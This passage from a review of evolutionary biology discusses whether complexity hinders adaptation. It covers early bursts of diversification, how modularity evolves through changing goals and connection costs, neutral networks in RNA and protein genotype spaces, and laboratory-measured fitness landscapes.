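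The early peaks themselves are in some doubt, because a group with more species will usually have more kinds of body by chance alone. Whalen, Hull and Briggs (2020, *Paleozoic ammonoid ecomorphometrics test ecospace availability as a driver of morphological diversification*) corrected for this in 749 species of ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid with coiled shells. The species span about 156 million years, and they show no burst of new shell shapes beyond what would be expected from the number of species, either when the group arose or after any of six extinctions. A simple version of either explanation would predict a burst at the start, and the ecological one would also predict bursts after extinctions. *Early bursts of body size and shape evolution are rare* likewise reports little support for early bursts among living animals.

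Other groups do show early bursts. Moon and Stubbs (2020), in *Early high rates and disparity in the evolution of ichthyosaurs*, found a clear one in these marine reptiles, which they attributed to opportunities in the Triassic seas. Ichthyosaurs appeared after the largest known mass extinction. But *Phenotypic Innovation and Adaptive Constraints in the Evolutionary Radiation of Palaeozoic Crinoids* points out that developmental constraints can produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone is not enough to identify the cause.

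Larger groups can also keep diversifying when the groups within them reach their limits early. According to *Evolution of phenotypic disparity in the plant kingdom*, early fossils in most lineages of vascular plants already lie near the limits of living forms, but the variety of the plant kingdom as a whole has kept increasing in episodes. Arthropods, molluscs and chordates (vertebrates and their closest relatives) have likewise expanded far beyond their Cambrian range of forms.

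Biologists could separate the developmental and ecological explanations by raising animals with altered features in a laboratory, with plenty of food and no competitors. If the animals die or are infertile even there, development is the obstacle. If they thrive but similar animals never establish themselves in nature, ecology is more likely. The evidence on neck vertebrae and gene kernels favours development by this standard, but it concerns a few features that researchers chose because they were unusually stable. A fairer test would estimate how many parts depend on each of many features, and check whether that number predicts how badly animals fare when the feature is altered.

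Another test is which features change when niches become vacant. If ecology limits change, any feature useful in the new niches should change, whereas if entrenchment does, features that many others depend on should stay fixed. The ammonoids' largest increase in shell variety came about eight million years after a mass extinction that had badly affected other drifting animals, and the number of drifting ammonoid species rose more than ninefold. Whalen and colleagues think competition may have kept ammonoids out of those niches until then. This supports an ecological limit on shell shape, but probably few other features depend on shell shape, so the case reveals little about more entrenched features.

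Even where development is the obstacle, the laboratory test applies only to present-day embryos. Zeng and Irie note that development changes over long periods, which can make previously impossible forms possible. The single-celled ancestor of all animals, plants and fungi could not have produced anything like a primate by mutation, yet primates are among its descendants.

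## Modularity and how it evolves

Kauffman, Orr and Wimsatt attributed the difficulty of improving a complex organism to the effects its parts have on one another. But those effects need not multiply as an organism gains parts. Many organisms are modular, meaning that their parts form groups whose members interact strongly with one another and weakly with other parts. If complexity means the number of parts, a modular organism could become far more complex without becoming much harder to improve, as long as the new parts form modules of their own.

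### Two watchmakers and a safe

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) made the case for modularity with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, they must put down their work, and anything unfinished falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so when he is interrupted he loses all his work on that watch. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten of the larger groups into a watch, so he loses only his work on the group he is assembling.

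Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time either man adds a part. Tempus then finishes a watch in about 43 of every million attempts, while Hora finishes a group nine times out of ten. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact calculation gives about 2,000, because Tempus has to add 2.3 million parts on average and Hora about 1,170. Simon's figure is higher because he counted five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts, when most of them succeed and take ten. Doubling the number of parts in a watch roughly doubles Hora's work but multiplies Tempus's by about 23,000.

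Simon warned against taking the numbers seriously for biology. He concluded that the time needed to evolve a complex form depends on how many stable intermediate forms lie on the way. He thought this explained why so many natural systems consist of modules made of smaller modules, since such "hierarchies are the ones that have the time to evolve."

The watchmakers are building something from scratch, whereas improving an existing organism is closer to Simon's other example, a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief who tries combinations at random needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. The clicks help because the thief can set each dial without disturbing the others. Simon thought the watchmaker example probably understates the advantage of modules in evolution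 and the safe example may overstate it.

Real modules are rarely as separate as the dials. Simon compared them to rooms in a building, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out within a room in hours but take days to even out between rooms. Over short periods, each room's temperature therefore changes almost independently of the others.

### Confining the effects of a mutation

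Wagner and Altenberg applied this idea to the genotype–phenotype map. They argued that improvements can accumulate only if improving one part does not usually undo what selection has already achieved in others. A modular map makes this likely because each gene mainly affects traits that serve the same function.

Suppose an organism has 100 parts, and a mutation that improves one part has an independent 5% chance of breaking each of the other parts it affects. If it affects all 99 others, the chance that they all still work is 0.6%. If it affects only the nine others in the improved part's module, the chance is 63%. With 1,000 parts, the first chance falls below one in 10<sup>22</sup>, but the second is still 63% if the modules stay the same size.

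One of Wagner and Altenberg's examples is the fruit fly gene *eyeless*. In 1995, researchers activated it in the wrong tissues, and flies grew extra eyes on their wings, legs and antennae. The eyes had corneas, bristles, pigment and light-sensitive cells, and they responded to light. One genetic signal had produced a whole organ in a new place without disrupting the relationships among its parts. The extra eyes were not an improvement, but they show that a complicated organ can develop as a unit.

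Modules can form when separate parts become linked, as when free-living bacteria became the mitochondria of larger cells. They can also form when an integrated whole divides into parts that vary independently. Wagner and Altenberg call this parcellation and think it has been the more common route in animals. Insects' ancestors, for example, had many similar body segments, which later became specialised.

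Parcellation is hard to explain by natural selection. Two organisms with the same traits have the same fitness today, even if mutations affect few traits in one and many in the other. The modular organism's descendants may adapt faster, but selection acts on differences in present fitness. Modularity can therefore spread only if it comes with a present advantage.

Wagner and Altenberg suggested that modularity could evolve when selection pushes one trait in a new direction while keeping others unchanged. Gene variants that suppress side effects on the other traits would then be useful immediately. But the process was slow in a simulation with 100 genes. The supply of variation in the trait under selection rose gradually for about 4,000 generations, during which the trait moved 14 standard deviations. Wagner and Altenberg concluded that biologists knew too little to judge this or any other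 explanation of how modularity evolves.

### Goals that change but share parts

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that modules evolve because organisms keep facing old problems in new combinations. They evolved simulated logic circuits with four inputs, x, y, z and w. One goal was to report whether x differs from y *and* z differs from w. The other replaced "and" with "or". They switched between the two goals every 20 generations.

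The two goals require different answers for eight of the 16 possible inputs, so a perfect circuit for one goal gets only half the answers right immediately after a switch to the other. But both goals require the same two comparisons, so a circuit with a separate module for each comparison needs to change only the part that combines their results. Lineages with such circuits recover first after each switch and leave more descendants. Because the goal switches every 20 generations, modularity repeatedly gives these lineages an immediate advantage.

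Kashtan and Alon's populations evolved modular circuits that adapted to each change of goal within a few generations. Control populations with a constant goal evolved circuits that solved the problem but were not modular. Switching between goals that had no subgoals in common did not produce modules either. When the researchers stopped switching goals, modular circuits gradually lost their modularity, since many non-modular circuits perform just as well.

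Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, later worked out the reason mathematically. A much simplified version has a network with two connections, of strengths a and b. The first goal requires a + b = 1, and the second requires a − b = 1. Each goal has a line of solutions, most of which use both connections. Only a = 1, b = 0, which drops the second connection, satisfies both goals. Under one goal, a population soon reaches that goal's line, and selection then does little to move it along the line. When the goals alternate, selection moves the population toward one line and then the other until it reaches the point where they cross. This also explains why changing goals can speed up evolution.

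Whether nature works like this is uncertain. Environments would have to change often, and in ways that recombine old problems, and nobody knows how common that is. Simulation results also conflict. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* alternated the targets of simulated gene networks, as a host and its parasite might do to each other, and found no increase in modularity under any settings tried, even when only half of each target changed. The networks still became able to produce new phenotypes because they evolved high sensitivity to mutation, so modularity is not the only route to fast adaptation. In 2025, *The variability of evolvability* compared many pairs of environments and found that the amount of evolvability that evolved depended heavily on which two landscapes the populations moved between.

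### A cost for every connection

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, offered an explanation for modularity that does not require a changing environment. Connections such as nerve fibres take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals. Selection to reduce these burdens would remove unnecessary connections, which might leave the network divided into modules.

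They tested this on a visual task that Kashtan and Alon had also used. A simulated eye has eight pixels, four on each side, and a neural network must decide whether both sides contain an object. Certain patterns count as objects, and each network is tested on all 256 possible images. The researchers ran 50 populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations, selecting only for correct answers. They ran another 50 that were also selected for low connection cost, measured by the squared lengths of all connections. They kept this second pressure weaker by letting it influence only a quarter of the selection decisions.

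Networks evolved with a penalty for connections had a median modularity score of 0.42, compared with 0.18 for those evolved without one. The score compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network. The best network's modules separated the left half of the eye from the right in 56% of the runs with a penalty and in none of the runs without one.

Networks evolved with a penalty on connections also performed better. Obtaining 50 networks that made no mistakes took 110 runs with the penalty and 320 without it. Clune and colleagues then gave these perfect networks a new task, to report an object on *either* side. The networks evolved with the penalty needed a median of three generations to become perfect again, and the others needed 65. When the order of the tasks was reversed, the medians were 12 and about 220. However, both tasks divide between left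 and right, so the test favoured networks with modules for each side. A new task that did not divide this way might have given a different result.

Several controls rule out simpler explanations:

- Replacing the cost with a random number, which selection also maximised, did not have the same effect, so merely adding a second objective is not enough.
- Counting connections instead of measuring their length still produced modules, as did shuffling the positions of the pixels, so the layout of the eye was not the cause.
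- Making mutations that delete connections ten times as common as those that add them produced neither sparse networks nor modules.
- With a task that depended on all eight pixels together, a cost still increased modularity, but by less.

To find out why the cost mattered, the researchers searched for the best network at every combination of cost and modularity. They found perfect networks throughout the range, so selection for performance alone would not favour modular ones. But the perfect networks with the lowest cost were modular. In this account, evolvability is a by-product of selection for lower cost. Changing goals can still add to it, and modularity was highest when the researchers combined changing goals with the cost.

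*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) later found that connection costs also lead to hierarchy, the arrangement of modules within modules that Simon had in mind. Networks that evolved without these costs did not become hierarchical, even when the task was. Hierarchy made networks more adaptable than modularity alone did.

The main doubt is whether the cost applies outside nervous systems and blood vessels, where the evidence for it is strongest. Clune and colleagues suggest that genes have a similar cost, because only a limited number of regulatory proteins can attach to the DNA near a gene, but they had no direct evidence that this produces modules. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* found that, in simulated gene networks, having few connections strengthened the modularity that other causes produced, as did random disturbances to the networks' starting states.

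How mutations work may matter as much as cost. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) found that the usual way of simulating a mutation, adding a random number to a connection's strength, rarely produces modules. Multiplying the strength by a random number does produce modules if the task is modular, because weak connections then tend to stay weak. They consider multiplication more realistic, since a mutation is more likely to weaken an existing interaction than to create a strong new one.

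More modularity is not always better. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) evolved networks to forecast a chaotic system, without selecting for modularity or low resource use. The networks settled into a narrow, intermediate range of modularity and came to use fewer resources within that range. Forecasting apparently required them to both separate and combine information.

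### When the task demands independent traits

The tasks used by Kashtan and Alon and by Clune had two halves, which gave modules an obvious place to form. *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks* (Le Nagard, Chao and Tenaillon, 2011) used a task with no such division. Networks received 100 input values one at a time, and selection favoured networks whose outputs followed a target curve. The curves ranged from the simplest, with one bend, to the hardest, with seven. Networks had four to 19 nodes, and populations of 500 evolved asexually for up to ten million generations.

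Complexity in this experiment was the number of independent directions in which mutations could change the outputs, much like the number of traits in Fisher's model. It depended more on the target curve, which explained 40% of the variation in complexity, than on network size, which explained 20%. For the simplest curve, networks of 19 nodes were no more complex than networks of four.

Networks became more complex by restricting pleiotropy. A typical mutation altered nearly all 100 outputs in the simplest networks but only some in complex ones. On one curve of medium difficulty, no network exceeded 40% of the maximum fitness unless mutations affected the equivalent of fewer than 45 outputs. Of 1,368 networks, 1,296 were more modular than expected by chance, although modularity accounted for only part of the restriction of pleiotropy.

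Orr compared organisms that could all reach the same optimum, so extra traits could only slow them down. In Le Nagard and colleagues' experiment, however, a network with few independent traits could not match a difficult curve. Complexity also had a disadvantage, because drift disturbs networks with many independent traits more than networks with few. When the researchers moved complex networks to an easier curve, the networks became simpler. The researchers did not test whether complex networks adapted faster.

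Mutations that raised fitness were no more likely than others to raise complexity, and among the mutations that spread, almost as many lowered complexity as raised it. Restricted pleiotropy seems to have been favored indirectly, because it let lineages keep improving. This indirect selection works more easily without sex, because recombination separates a gene variant that improves the genotype-phenotype map from the useful mutations it makes possible, so the result may apply better to bacteria than to animals.

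### Many peaks but good ones

In *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima*, Ghafari, Castro Cabrera and colleagues (2026) compared fitness landscapes with the same average amount of epistasis, measured by how closely a mutation's effect in one genotype matches its effect in a neighbouring one. Collecting the interactions into separate blocks of genes slightly increased the number of peaks, although one might expect modules to make the landscape smoother. Confining the interactions to a small share of the genes greatly reduced the number of peaks.

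Their formulas give about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> peaks for a landscape of 100 genes with two variants each, in ten blocks of ten, where genes interact fully within a block and not at all between blocks. Spreading the same amount of epistasis evenly over all the genes gives about 10<sup>18</sup> peaks. Concentrating it in about 30 genes, so that the other 70 don't interact, gives about 50 million. The 40-fold increase from an even spread to blocks is small only compared with this full range.

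Blocks create many peaks because any combination of one peak from each block is a peak of the whole landscape. The total number of peaks is therefore the product of the numbers in each block. A gene without interactions has a single best variant, so it does not increase the total.

Populations can still reach good peaks when a landscape has many. On the three-gene landscape with epistasis, a walk from abc reaches the higher of the two peaks seven times in twelve, assuming each possible step is equally likely. The table shows the results for an organism made of several such blocks, whose fitness is the average of the blocks' fitnesses.

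| Blocks | Genes | Peaks | Chance of reaching the highest peak | Average final fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 58% | 1.475 |
| 10 | 30 | 1,024 | 0.5% | 1.475 |
| 100 | 300 | about 10<sup>30</sup> | about 4 in 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.475 |

With 100 blocks, a population will never reach the best genotype, but on average it does as well as it would with one block. Each block improves by its own walk, so a block that gets stuck does not stop the others. As in the NK model with a fixed number of partners per gene, adding genes does not lower the peaks that populations reach. The number of peaks is therefore a poor measure of how hard a modular organism is to improve.

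The comparison is also a hard test for modules because it holds total epistasis constant, so interactions removed between blocks are replaced by interactions within them. Parcellation may instead simply suppress interactions between modules, which should usually reduce both total epistasis and the number of peaks.

Measurements of real landscapes don't yet show which pattern is typical. Ghafari and colleagues compared their formulas with measured landscapes of three to five genes, which have little room for modules. The average number of peaks was close to the prediction for evenly spread epistasis, but a model with separate blocks fitted nearly as well.

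### Modules in living organisms

Biologists have found some of the patterns that the simulations predict. In 2007, Merav Parter, Kashtan and Alon reported that bacteria from more changeable environments have more modular metabolic networks, as the theory of changing goals implies. The theory also requires that the environments present old problems in new combinations, which the correlation does not show. In animals, neurons seem to be arranged so that the total length of wiring is close to the minimum, which fits the theory of connection costs. Neither finding is a direct observation of modules evolving, which is why researchers rely so much on simulated networks.

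Experiments have shown more about how existing modules improve. In *Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection*, Venkataram, Monasky and colleagues (2020) studied *Escherichia coli* with defects in the machinery that builds proteins. Selection first improved this machinery, but shifted to other parts of the cell before the repair was complete, even though helpful mutations were still available. Bacteria that rarely exchange genes cannot easily combine helpful mutations from different individuals, so the lineages carrying them compete, and the mutations with the largest benefits spread. Improving one module can therefore stall the improvement of another, even when no mutation in one harms the other. The same competition occurred in the simulations of circuits and networks, but few of those studies measured it.

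A stalled module can start improving again. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* (Kim, Ardell and Kryazhimskiy, 2026) models an organism with two traits. As one trait improves, it has fewer helpful mutations left and each helps less, so a larger share of later improvements occurs in the other. If each mutation affects only one trait, the two eventually improve in step. In that case, when helpful mutations spread one at a time and selection is four times as strong on one trait, that trait's distance from its optimum settles at a quarter of the other's. If every mutation affects both traits, the one under stronger selection gets further and further ahead.

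Their model predicts that genomes evolve in two phases, first approaching this balance and then keeping it. Kim and colleagues found support for this in DNA data from Richard Lenski's experiment, which has followed populations of *E. coli* since 1988. This is evidence that modularity shapes adaptation in a real organism, but it doesn't show how the modules arose.

Imperfect separation between modules can be useful. Taylor and Rice (2026), in *Transcription Factor Promiscuity Drives Regulatory Rewiring and Evolvability in Gene Networks*, review nearly a decade of experiments on the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In one experiment, published in 2015, researchers deleted the gene that switches on the bacterium's flagella, the whip-like structures it swims with. Within four days, some bacteria could swim again because mutations had enabled a protein that normally regulates nitrogen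 use to do the deleted gene's job. These bacteria had poorer control of their nitrogen use. Taylor and Rice trace such changes to crosstalk, the tendency of regulatory proteins to bind weakly to DNA that is not their usual target.

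## Neutral networks and paths through large genotype spaces

Modularity limits how much the parts of an organism interfere with one another. Another reply to Kauffman is that a large genotype offers more ways around the interference. Complexity here means the number of genes, or of sites in a sequence, that can mutate, which biologists call the number of dimensions of the genotype space. Each added gene gives every genotype at least one more neighbour, so a population that can't improve in one direction has more directions in which it might. Biologists disagree about how much these extra dimensions help populations reach fitter genotypes.

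### Turning WORD into GENE

In 1969 the plant physiologist Frank Salisbury calculated that possible amino-acid sequences vastly outnumber the proteins that could ever have existed on Earth. He concluded that mutation had almost no chance of producing a working protein, which would leave selection with nothing to act on.

Maynard Smith (1970), in *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space*, replied by comparing protein evolution to a word game. Players change one letter at a time, and every intermediate must be a word, so WORD can become GENE by way of WORE, GORE and GONE. Similarly, proteins can evolve even if working ones are extremely rare among all sequences, as long as they lie next to other working proteins.

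Suppose single mutations can turn a protein into N others, and a fraction f of these work at least as well in some environment. If fN is greater than 1, working proteins form a network that evolution can travel along. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours, because each amino acid can change into 19 others. Under the genetic code, a single mutation can reach about 1,000 of these, so about one in 1,000 has to work for the network to exist. By 1970, evidence that many amino-acid changes do little or no harm made this easy to believe.

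Longer sequences aren't necessarily better connected. An eight-letter word has 200 neighbours, twice as many as a four-letter word, but Maynard Smith noted that eight-letter English words form small, isolated groups. As strings get longer, the share that are words falls faster than the number of neighbours grows. Greater length opens more paths only if the share of neighbours that work falls more slowly than the number of neighbours grows.

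### When viable genotypes join up

The theoretical biologist Sergey Gavrilets gave the argument a mathematical form in the 1990s. *Percolation on fitness landscapes*, by Gravner, Pitman and Gavrilets, describes the simplest version, in which each genotype has L genes with two variants each and is viable with probability p, independently of the others. A viable genotype then has about pL viable neighbours, each of which has about pL more, and so on. This chain of neighbours can keep growing only if pL is greater than one. So once p exceeds 1/L, a large part of the viable genotypes join into one connected set. Mathematicians call this percolation.

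With 1,000 genes, the threshold is 0.1%. If 0.05% of genotypes are viable, each has half a viable neighbour on average, and even the largest cluster is tiny compared with the roughly 10<sup>297</sup> viable genotypes. If 0.2% are viable, each has two viable neighbours on average, and about 80% of all viable genotypes belong to a single set. With ten genes, the same thing would require more than 10% of genotypes to be viable. (Connecting every last viable genotype takes a share above one half, however many genes there are.)

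Real viable genotypes are not scattered at random, and their arrangement can matter more than their share of all genotypes. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 genes each have a lethal variant and the other 900 make no difference. Only one genotype in 10<sup>30</sup> is viable, far below the threshold. Yet all the viable genotypes are connected, because a population can change any of the 900 genes freely. As in Maynard Smith's condition, the important quantity is the share of a viable genotype's neighbours that are also viable, here 90%. But Gravner and colleagues point out that when certain pairs of gene variants are lethal together, the expected number of viable genotypes can be enormous even though most such landscapes contain none.

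A connected set of viable genotypes lets a population move without dying, but it doesn't guarantee improvement. The same calculation applies to genotypes above any chosen level of fitness, which join up only if they make up more than 1/L of the total. On an uncorrelated landscape, where fitness is random from one genotype to the next, Kauffman and Levin's adaptive walks stop at roughly the level that 1/L of genotypes exceed. Percolation therefore takes a population no higher on such a landscape than an adaptive walk would.

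Populations may also make little use of long neutral routes. In *Predicting Evolution and Visualizing High–dimensional Fitness Landscapes*, Østman and Adami simulated populations of 100 that could reach a target by two routes. One took four neutral mutations, and the other took only two, but the first of these cut fitness by 30%. Unless mutations were very rare, the populations took the shorter route. A few carriers of the harmful mutation survived long enough for one to acquire the second mutation.

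Østman and Adami also object that peaks don't disappear as dimensions increase. In NK landscapes where each gene interacts with eight others, they found that the number of peaks grew exponentially with the number of genes, with no sign of flat ridges between them. But the NK model could not have produced flat ridges, because it draws fitness contributions from a continuous range, which means two neighbouring genotypes almost never have exactly the same fitness.

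### Many sequences, one shape

RNA provides a better test, because biologists can calculate which sequences share a phenotype. A strand folds when its units pair up. G pairs with C and, more weakly, with U, while A pairs with U. Mutations in the unpaired stretches often leave the shape unchanged. There are about 10<sup>18</sup> sequences of 30 units but only about 45 million shapes, or about 25 billion sequences per shape on average.

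RNA sequences are divided very unevenly among shapes. For strands of 30 units made only of G and C, *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* reports that about a tenth of the shapes account for more than 93% of the sequences. With the full four-letter alphabet, even a shape formed by only one in a million sequences of that length has about a trillion sequences. Jörg, Martin and Wagner (2008), in *Neutral network sizes of biological RNA molecules can be computed*, found that the sets of sequences sharing a shape with RNA molecules from living things are not unusually small.

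The RNA sequences that fold into a given shape don't all form one neutral network. A G–C pair can become G–U and then A–U, one base at a time, but it can't become C–G without passing through a mismatch. Each pair therefore tends to double the number of separate networks, and a shape with ten pairs typically has at least 1,024. A population can explore only the network it is on unless it passes through less fit sequences to reach another.

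### Robust shapes and evolvable populations

In 2008, Andreas Wagner resolved an apparent conflict between robustness and evolvability by showing that they are negatively correlated for single sequences but positively correlated for whole shapes. A sequence that keeps its shape after most mutations produces few new shapes. Across 75,000 sequences, robustness had a correlation of −0.64 with the number of different shapes within one mutation. For 25,000 shapes, the correlation between robustness and the number of new shapes within one mutation of their networks was 0.55.

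The signs differ because common shapes have far larger networks than rare ones but are only somewhat more robust. In Wagner's sample, the number of sequences per shape varied 1,600-fold, while robustness varied only 37-fold. Sequences in different parts of a network also tend to border different shapes, so a larger network borders more new shapes in total.

Part of the 0.55 correlation between robustness and evolvability comes from how Wagner estimated evolvability. He counted the new shapes around 100 sequences from each network and multiplied that count by how common the network's own shape was. Since common shapes are more robust, the multiplication alone would produce some correlation.

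His simulations of evolving populations avoid the problem. Each began with 500 identical sequences, which mutated once per generation, and any mutant that lost the original shape died. After ten generations, populations with a common shape had 2,118 different shapes within one mutation, compared with 874 for populations with a rare shape. Fewer mutants died in the robust populations, so those populations spread over their network faster. The advantage also appeared in populations of ten with rare mutations, which explored their networks one sequence at a time.

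This benefit requires different genotypes on a network to have different neighbours. In the general model of Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010), the condition is that each genotype has access to far fewer phenotypes than the landscape contains. If every genotype could already produce every phenotype, neutral mutations would give access to no new ones, and robustness would only reduce the supply of variation.

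Access to more shapes also does not necessarily make a useful one easier to find. When Wagner ran searches for a particular target shape, the robustness of the starting sequence had almost no effect on how long they took. A typical search passed through 63 different shapes, so it soon lost any advantage it had started with. The best predictor of search time was how common the target shape was, but it was a weak predictor.

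### Open paths when fitness is random

In *The structure of genotype-phenotype maps makes fitness landscapes navigable*, Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert (2022) tested whether neutral networks open routes to the fittest phenotypes. They gave every phenotype, here a folded shape, a random fitness. They then picked a starting shape and a target, and checked whether any series of single mutations, including neutral ones, led from one to the other without ever lowering fitness. They used RNA and simplified proteins that fold on a grid, some of which have to fill a square or a cube while others can fold freely.

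| Molecule | Average sequences per shape | Sequences with no usable shape | Chance of an open path |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA, 12 units | 42,000 | 85% | 97% |
| RNA, 15 units | 870,000 | 65% | 98% |
| Protein filling a 5 × 5 square | 11,000 | 82% | 99.5% |
| Protein filling a 3 × 3 × 3 cube | 160 | 94% | 67% |
| Freely folding protein, 20 units | 5 | 98% | 0.4% |
| Freely folding protein, 25 units | 7 | 98% | 1.3% |

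Paths are nearly always open when each shape has thousands of sequences, but rarely when it has only a few. To check that the networks were responsible, Greenbury and colleagues swapped shapes between randomly chosen sequences. Each shape kept the same number of sequences, but those sequences no longer lay next to one another. The chance of an open path fell from 97% to 38% for 12-unit RNA and from 99.5% to 10% for the square proteins. Paths also closed when only some of the sites could mutate, so the number of dimensions matters too.

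A neutral network behaves like a single genotype with many neighbours. If it borders on 2,000 other phenotypes with random fitnesses, its chance of being a peak is one in 2,001, compared with at least one in 91 for a single 30-unit RNA sequence with its 90 neighbours. *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps* shows that network sizes and the number of phenotypes each network borders on are enough to predict how rugged a landscape with random fitnesses will be.

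Greenbury and colleagues then studied the shapes of natural RNA molecules 20 to 40 nucleotides long. Nearly every search that finished found an open path. Without neutral steps, the share was between 27% and 63%. But about half the searches at 40 nucleotides did not finish, and those may have been the harder ones.

Simulated populations did much worse than the searches. About 30% of populations with many mutants at a time reached the target along an open path at 20 units, and almost none did at 40. The rest got stuck on the far more numerous paths that lead elsewhere. When fitness instead rose with similarity to the target shape, nearly all the completed runs succeeded. Random fitness is a deliberately harsh assumption, while rewarding similarity is a generous one because it guides the population toward the target. Natural selection on molecules probably lies somewhere in between.

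### Landscapes measured in the laboratory

The models assume how fitness depends on shape, but experiments can measure fitness or something close to it. In 2006 Daniel Weinreich and colleagues made all 32 combinations of five mutations that together greatly improve a bacterial enzyme's ability to resist an antibiotic. A population could acquire the five mutations in 120 orders. Resistance increased at every step in only 18 of them, as Srivastava and colleagues recount in their 2026 review. Epistasis blocked 85% of the direct paths, but a population could still reach the best enzyme by the remaining ones.

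Counting only direct paths leaves out detours, in which a population gains a mutation, loses it and later regains it. Suppose B is harmful without A and helpful with it, while A always helps. A population with B alone can lose B, gain A and then regain B, with fitness rising at each step. In *Simple sign epistasis and evolutionary detours in fitness landscapes*, Ribeca, Castro and colleagues (2026) proved that such detours exist exactly when one mutation reverses whether another helps or harms, but not vice versa. As long as no two mutations reverse each other's effects, every genotype has an uphill path to the landscape's single peak, so these one-sided reversals slow populations down but don't trap them. In small measured landscapes with weak epistasis, they found one-sided reversals to be much more common than mutual ones.

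Researchers can now measure far larger landscapes. Papkou and colleagues (2023) edited nine DNA sites in the *E. coli* gene for dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. They measured the fitness of more than 260,000 genotypes and found 514 peaks, but also many uphill paths to the highest ones. A completely random landscape of that size would have about 9,400 peaks, so this one is rugged but far from random.

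Westmann and colleagues (2024) studied TetR, a bacterial protein that switches genes off by binding to DNA. They measured how strongly it acted on 17,765 versions of its binding site and found 2,092 peaks, only a few of them higher than the natural sequence. Most simulated populations ended up somewhere worse, but about 20% reached one of the high peaks, which is impressive with so many others to get stuck on.

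Both teams described their landscapes as rugged yet navigable. Results from most of the earlier, smaller landscapes had suggested that more peaks make the high ones harder to reach.

### Having a path and taking it

Part of the evidence for navigability is that high peaks have large basins. A peak's basin is the set of genotypes with at least one uphill path to it. In the dihydrofolate reductase landscape, all the high peaks share essentially the same very large basin. But Srivastava and colleagues report that large basins are common even where fitness is completely random. In such random landscapes, with four variants per site and long sequences, the average peak's basin contains about 53% of all genotypes. A genotype can lie in the basins of thousands of peaks, but it will reach only one of them.

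The opposite problem occurs in NK landscapes in which each gene interacts with a small, fixed number of others. As genes are added, the chance that any uphill path connects two distant genotypes falls toward zero. Some pairs of genes block each other regardless of the rest of the genotype, and a long path has to get past many such pairs. Yet Kauffman and Weinberger found that walks end at higher fitness on these landscapes than on completely random ones. A population can reach high fitness without a path to a particular distant genotype if there are good genotypes nearby.

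Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose measuring where populations end up. To calculate their measure, navigational ruggedness, they divide the average fitness that walks reach by the fitness of the highest peak, then subtract the result from one. For walks from abc on the three-gene landscape with epistasis, the average is 1.475 and the highest peak is 1.6, so the measure is 0.08. It is also 0.08 for an organism made of 100 such three-gene blocks, whose landscape has about 10<sup>30</sup> peaks.

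Extra dimensions can add paths to the highest peak and still make it harder to reach. In one family of model landscapes, which combine a general slope with random bumps, giving each site more possible variants increased the number of uphill paths to the highest peak. But the number of paths to other peaks grew even faster, so a smaller share of all uphill paths led to the highest one.

Neutral networks can also keep populations from reaching the fittest shape. In 2014 Steffen Schaper and Ard Louis simulated populations of 12-unit RNA on a network that bordered two fitter shapes, one common and one rare. The common shape could take over even when the rare one was fitter, because mutation produced the common one much more often. If mutation produces one shape 1,000 times as often as another, and the rarer shape has twice the advantage, the common one is still about 500 times as likely to spread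 first. Large networks can trap populations, too. On a landscape of computer-generated figures called biomorphs, 32% of walks were still moving across a flat region after a million steps.

### A single peak that takes too long to climb

A population can fail to reach the top of a landscape even when there is only one peak and the population can't get stuck below it. Artem Kaznatcheev (2019) constructed single-peaked landscapes with no mutual reversals, on which a population that always moves to its fittest neighbour needs an astronomical number of steps to reach the peak. On one with 120 genes, a population taking one step per second would need longer than the time since the Big Bang. Without epistasis, the climb would take at most 120 steps. The path is so long because the population has to gain and lose the same variants repeatedly.

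Nobody knows whether nature contains such landscapes. Srivastava and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about organisms from these models, because computer scientists designed them to study search methods. The size of the steps is another reason for doubt. If fitness rose a millionfold over 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> steps, about one for every second since the universe began, the average step would raise it by about three parts in 10<sup>17</sup>. Drift would overwhelm selection for gains that small in any known species, so a real population would wander among nearly equal genotypes instead of following the path. Milder versions, in which detours make a climb ten or a hundred times as long, are more plausible and would slow adaptation without stopping it.

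### Measurements that could settle the question

Srivastava and colleagues think too few large landscapes have been measured to say what is typical, and they call for measurements across more organisms and levels of organisation. Larger maps alone won't be enough, because each added DNA site quadruples the number of genotypes. Fifteen sites already give about a billion, so a complete map of even one gene is impossible.

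Researchers could instead test whether extra dimensions help. The nine-site map of dihydrofolate reductase contains more than 32,000 smaller maps in which five sites vary and the other four stay fixed. If extra dimensions help, simulated walks that can use all nine sites should end at higher fitness than walks from the same genotypes that can use only five. Researchers could then start laboratory populations from many points on a mapped landscape to see whether real bacteria go where the simulated walks do.

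Even a clear result would apply to only one molecule, whereas an organism's fitness depends on thousands of genes, and mutations in different genes may interact differently from mutations within one. To test the claim about complexity, biologists would have to map combinations of mutations across several genes, in both simple and complex organisms, and compare how many harmless and helpful neighbours a typical genotype has. If those numbers hold steady or rise with the number of genes, extra dimensions do open routes, but if they fall, complex organisms are more like eight-letter words, with few routes to change.

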